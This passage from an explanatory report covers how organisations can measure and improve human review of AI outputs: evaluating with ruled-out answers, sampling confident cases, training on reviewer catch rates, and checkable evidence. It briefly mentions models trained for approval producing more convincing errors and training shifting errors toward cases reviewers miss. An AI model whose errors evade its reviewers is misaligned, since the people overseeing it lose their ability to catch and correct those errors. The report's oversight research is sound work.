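Ruling out an answer gives less information than naming the right one. For the same precision, evaluators need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the AI's accuracy. This factor is 3.4 in the example above, but it rises to 71 with 16 possible answers and an AI that is right 20% of the time. The method is therefore least efficient for questions that have many possible answers and are hard for the AI.

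Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on existing question sets. The second column below uses only ruled-out answers, 300 for each test except GPQA, which had 120. The third combines the same number of correct answers with a larger number of ruled-out ones. The ranges show the standard deviation over three runs.

| Test | Accuracy on the full test | Ruled-out answers only | Both kinds of label |
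|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 12.5 | 78.0% ± 1.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 3.8 | 65.1% ± 1.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 10.8 | 44.9% ± 3.8 |

The averages were mostly close, but single runs using only ruled-out answers could be far off. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the AI had to choose among 16 industries. The accuracy estimated from ruled-out answers was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from correct answers.

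Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide software that automatically designs AI workflows. The resulting systems did better than manually designed ones on three tests, although the researchers reported whichever of two versions of the score worked better.

No specialists took part. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers, so every "no" was correct. If real specialists wrongly said "no" to 10% of the cases that belonged to their field, then in the example with four answers, an AI that was right 85% of the time would appear to be right only about 77% of the time. A wrong "yes" could make the AI look more accurate than it is, if the same misleading clue had fooled both the specialist and the AI.

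If specialists are reliable, evaluators can test a single system more directly by asking the specialist whose field contains the AI's answer whether it is right. One question is then enough to judge each case, but the specialist would know what the AI had answered and might defer to it. Choosing the specialist at random avoids that, and evaluators can use the same labels to test other systems.

### Sending some confident cases to people

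Once an organisation knows where errors go uncaught, it can change the router, the model's training or the way people review. The simplest change is to have the router send people a small random share of its high-confidence cases. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for auditing, in which robust methods mix uncertainty-based sampling with uniform sampling in case the uncertainty estimates are wrong.

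In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the router left 1,638 sentences to the AI, which got roughly 125 of them wrong. A random 5% sample would have contained about 82 sentences, including about six of these mistakes. Checking that sample would have taken modest effort and been enough to show that confident answers are sometimes wrong.

The sample should go to people like the trained fact-checkers who decided the correct answers in that experiment. Judging by their overall results, ordinary raters would have made about 15 mistakes on those 82 sentences, so most of their disagreements with the AI would have been false alarms. Replacing the AI's answers with theirs would lower accuracy.

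A 5% sample directly corrects at most 5% of the confident mistakes. It is mainly useful for measuring the rest and for supplying labels for cases that people would otherwise stop labelling. The sample can still miss rare mistakes. If the AI were wrong on only one confident sentence in 1,000, a sample of 82 would probably contain no mistakes.

### Penalising the errors reviewers miss

Developers could also add the catch rate, d(x), to the training objective. For cases that the model decides and a person reviews, they would replace the model's loss, m(x), with

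m(x) × (1 − d(x)) + cost of review

In the earlier X-ray example, preventing a mistake on the second type of image would be worth nine times as much as preventing one on the first, because reviewers miss 90% of mistakes on the second type and 10% on the first. The router might not change, since the model is still more accurate than a doctor on both types. The gain would come from training the model more on the second type or adding a better check there.

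The evidence that this can work is indirect. Wilder and colleagues' joint training did move errors away from slides that pathologists misread, but the models were small and the loss used unaided accuracy instead of catch rates. Amin and colleagues' two-model remedy is designed to improve the whole team's accuracy, without accounting for which errors people catch. In large models, there may be little trade-off between kinds of error, in which case the new objective would change little. Where it does change the model, it may leave reviewers with more errors to correct, which takes time and could wear them out.

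The more serious danger is a mistaken estimate of the catch rate. Suppose developers believe that reviewers catch 50% of type A errors and 90% of type B errors, and a change in training would remove ten type A errors and add 20 type B errors. The developers would expect reviewers to miss five fewer type A errors and two more type B errors, a net drop of three. If reviewers really catch only 30% of type B errors, they will miss 14 more of those, and the total number of missed errors will rise by nine.

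If developers estimate how often reviewers catch errors in 50 types of case, some estimates will be too high by chance, and training will tend to shift the model's errors toward those types because they look safest. Planted errors that are easy to spot would inflate the estimates further. The estimates are also based on the old model's errors, and the new model's may be more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found after training models for human approval.

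Developers can reduce the risk by assuming a catch rate at the low end of the plausible range, which is 16% for the audit where reviewers caught four of eight errors. They can also reject any change that increases total errors beyond a fixed limit, and measure catch rates again after each round of training. Repeating the measurement requires new expert audits each time, which may cost more than the training.

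### Asking for a judgement before showing the AI's

If reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer, it can't influence their initial view. The safety net in the German screening study works this way. But reviewers who answer first can still defer to the AI afterward, as the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues showed.

Answering first helps least on human-hard cases, because a reviewer's first judgement helps only if it is right. In the earlier example, reviewers working alone were right on 40% of hard cases and kept half of those answers, so comparing answers caught only 20% of the AI's errors on those cases. If answering first made reviewers keep 90% of their right answers, they would still catch only 36%. They might also keep more of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

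Asking people for a first judgement on every case removes much of the reason for using the AI, because they have to decide each case in full. An organisation could ask for first judgements on a random sample instead. With correct answers for the same cases, the sample would show which ones people find hard and how often they abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's. The AI shouldn't have access to the person's judgement before giving its own, or it may repeat it.

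### Teaching reviewers where the AI fails

People could also learn in advance which cases to be suspicious of. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, for example as "highway during the night". People then practise on an example from each group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and learn whether to trust the AI on similar cases.

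Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition.

| | Traffic lights in blurred photographs | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

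The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the photographs but had no effect on the questions. Telling people case by case whether to trust the AI, without lessons, didn't significantly help on either task and may have made them worse at the questions. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons failed on the questions because the AI was much more accurate than people and its explanations were convincing. Reviewers also most need help under those conditions.

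Knowing the AI's weak points may not be enough. If an AI is wrong on 30% of a certain kind of case, a reviewer who ignores it there does better only if their own error rate is below 30%, and on cases that are hard for people it may be 40%. It would be more useful to teach reviewers to send such cases to a specialist or order another test.

The lessons also take work to prepare, since developers need correct answers and records of how people behave with the AI. They can become outdated when developers retrain the model, and reviewers who have learned that the AI is reliable on certain cases may then check those cases less. Mozannar and colleagues warn that inaccurate recommendations could lower performance.

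### Requiring evidence that someone can check

When a reviewer can't judge an answer, a simple program can sometimes check the evidence for it. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker caught all 553 faults that researchers had planted in research claims. Two versions of an AI judge with the same evidence caught 61.8% and 57.7%. One version accepted 84.75 as matching 84.77, a larger difference than the rules allowed. The checker was also about nine times faster. However, a program like this works only when someone has stated exactly what the claim requires.

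Making a reviewer consult the source can also help. One system that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had to retrieve and read the papers an article cited. In astrophysics it caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning it caught 53.3%, but three systems that didn't have to retrieve the papers caught slightly more, apparently because the models already knew that literature better. These were AI reviewers, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to people. But the pattern suggests that a source helps most when the reviewer doesn't already know what it contains.

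Organisations may need to decide who must respond when a check contradicts the AI, because evidence of an error doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A human reviewer with a long record to read could easily miss the same evidence.

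Omissions are the hardest errors to expose this way. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tested a checker on mathematical models of planning problems, including models that lacked a required constraint. The checker caught every omission when it had an independent description of what each model should contain, but none when it could use only the faulty model's own declarations. Likewise, a pathologist looking for tumours that an AI system missed needs a list of areas to examine that doesn't come from that system.
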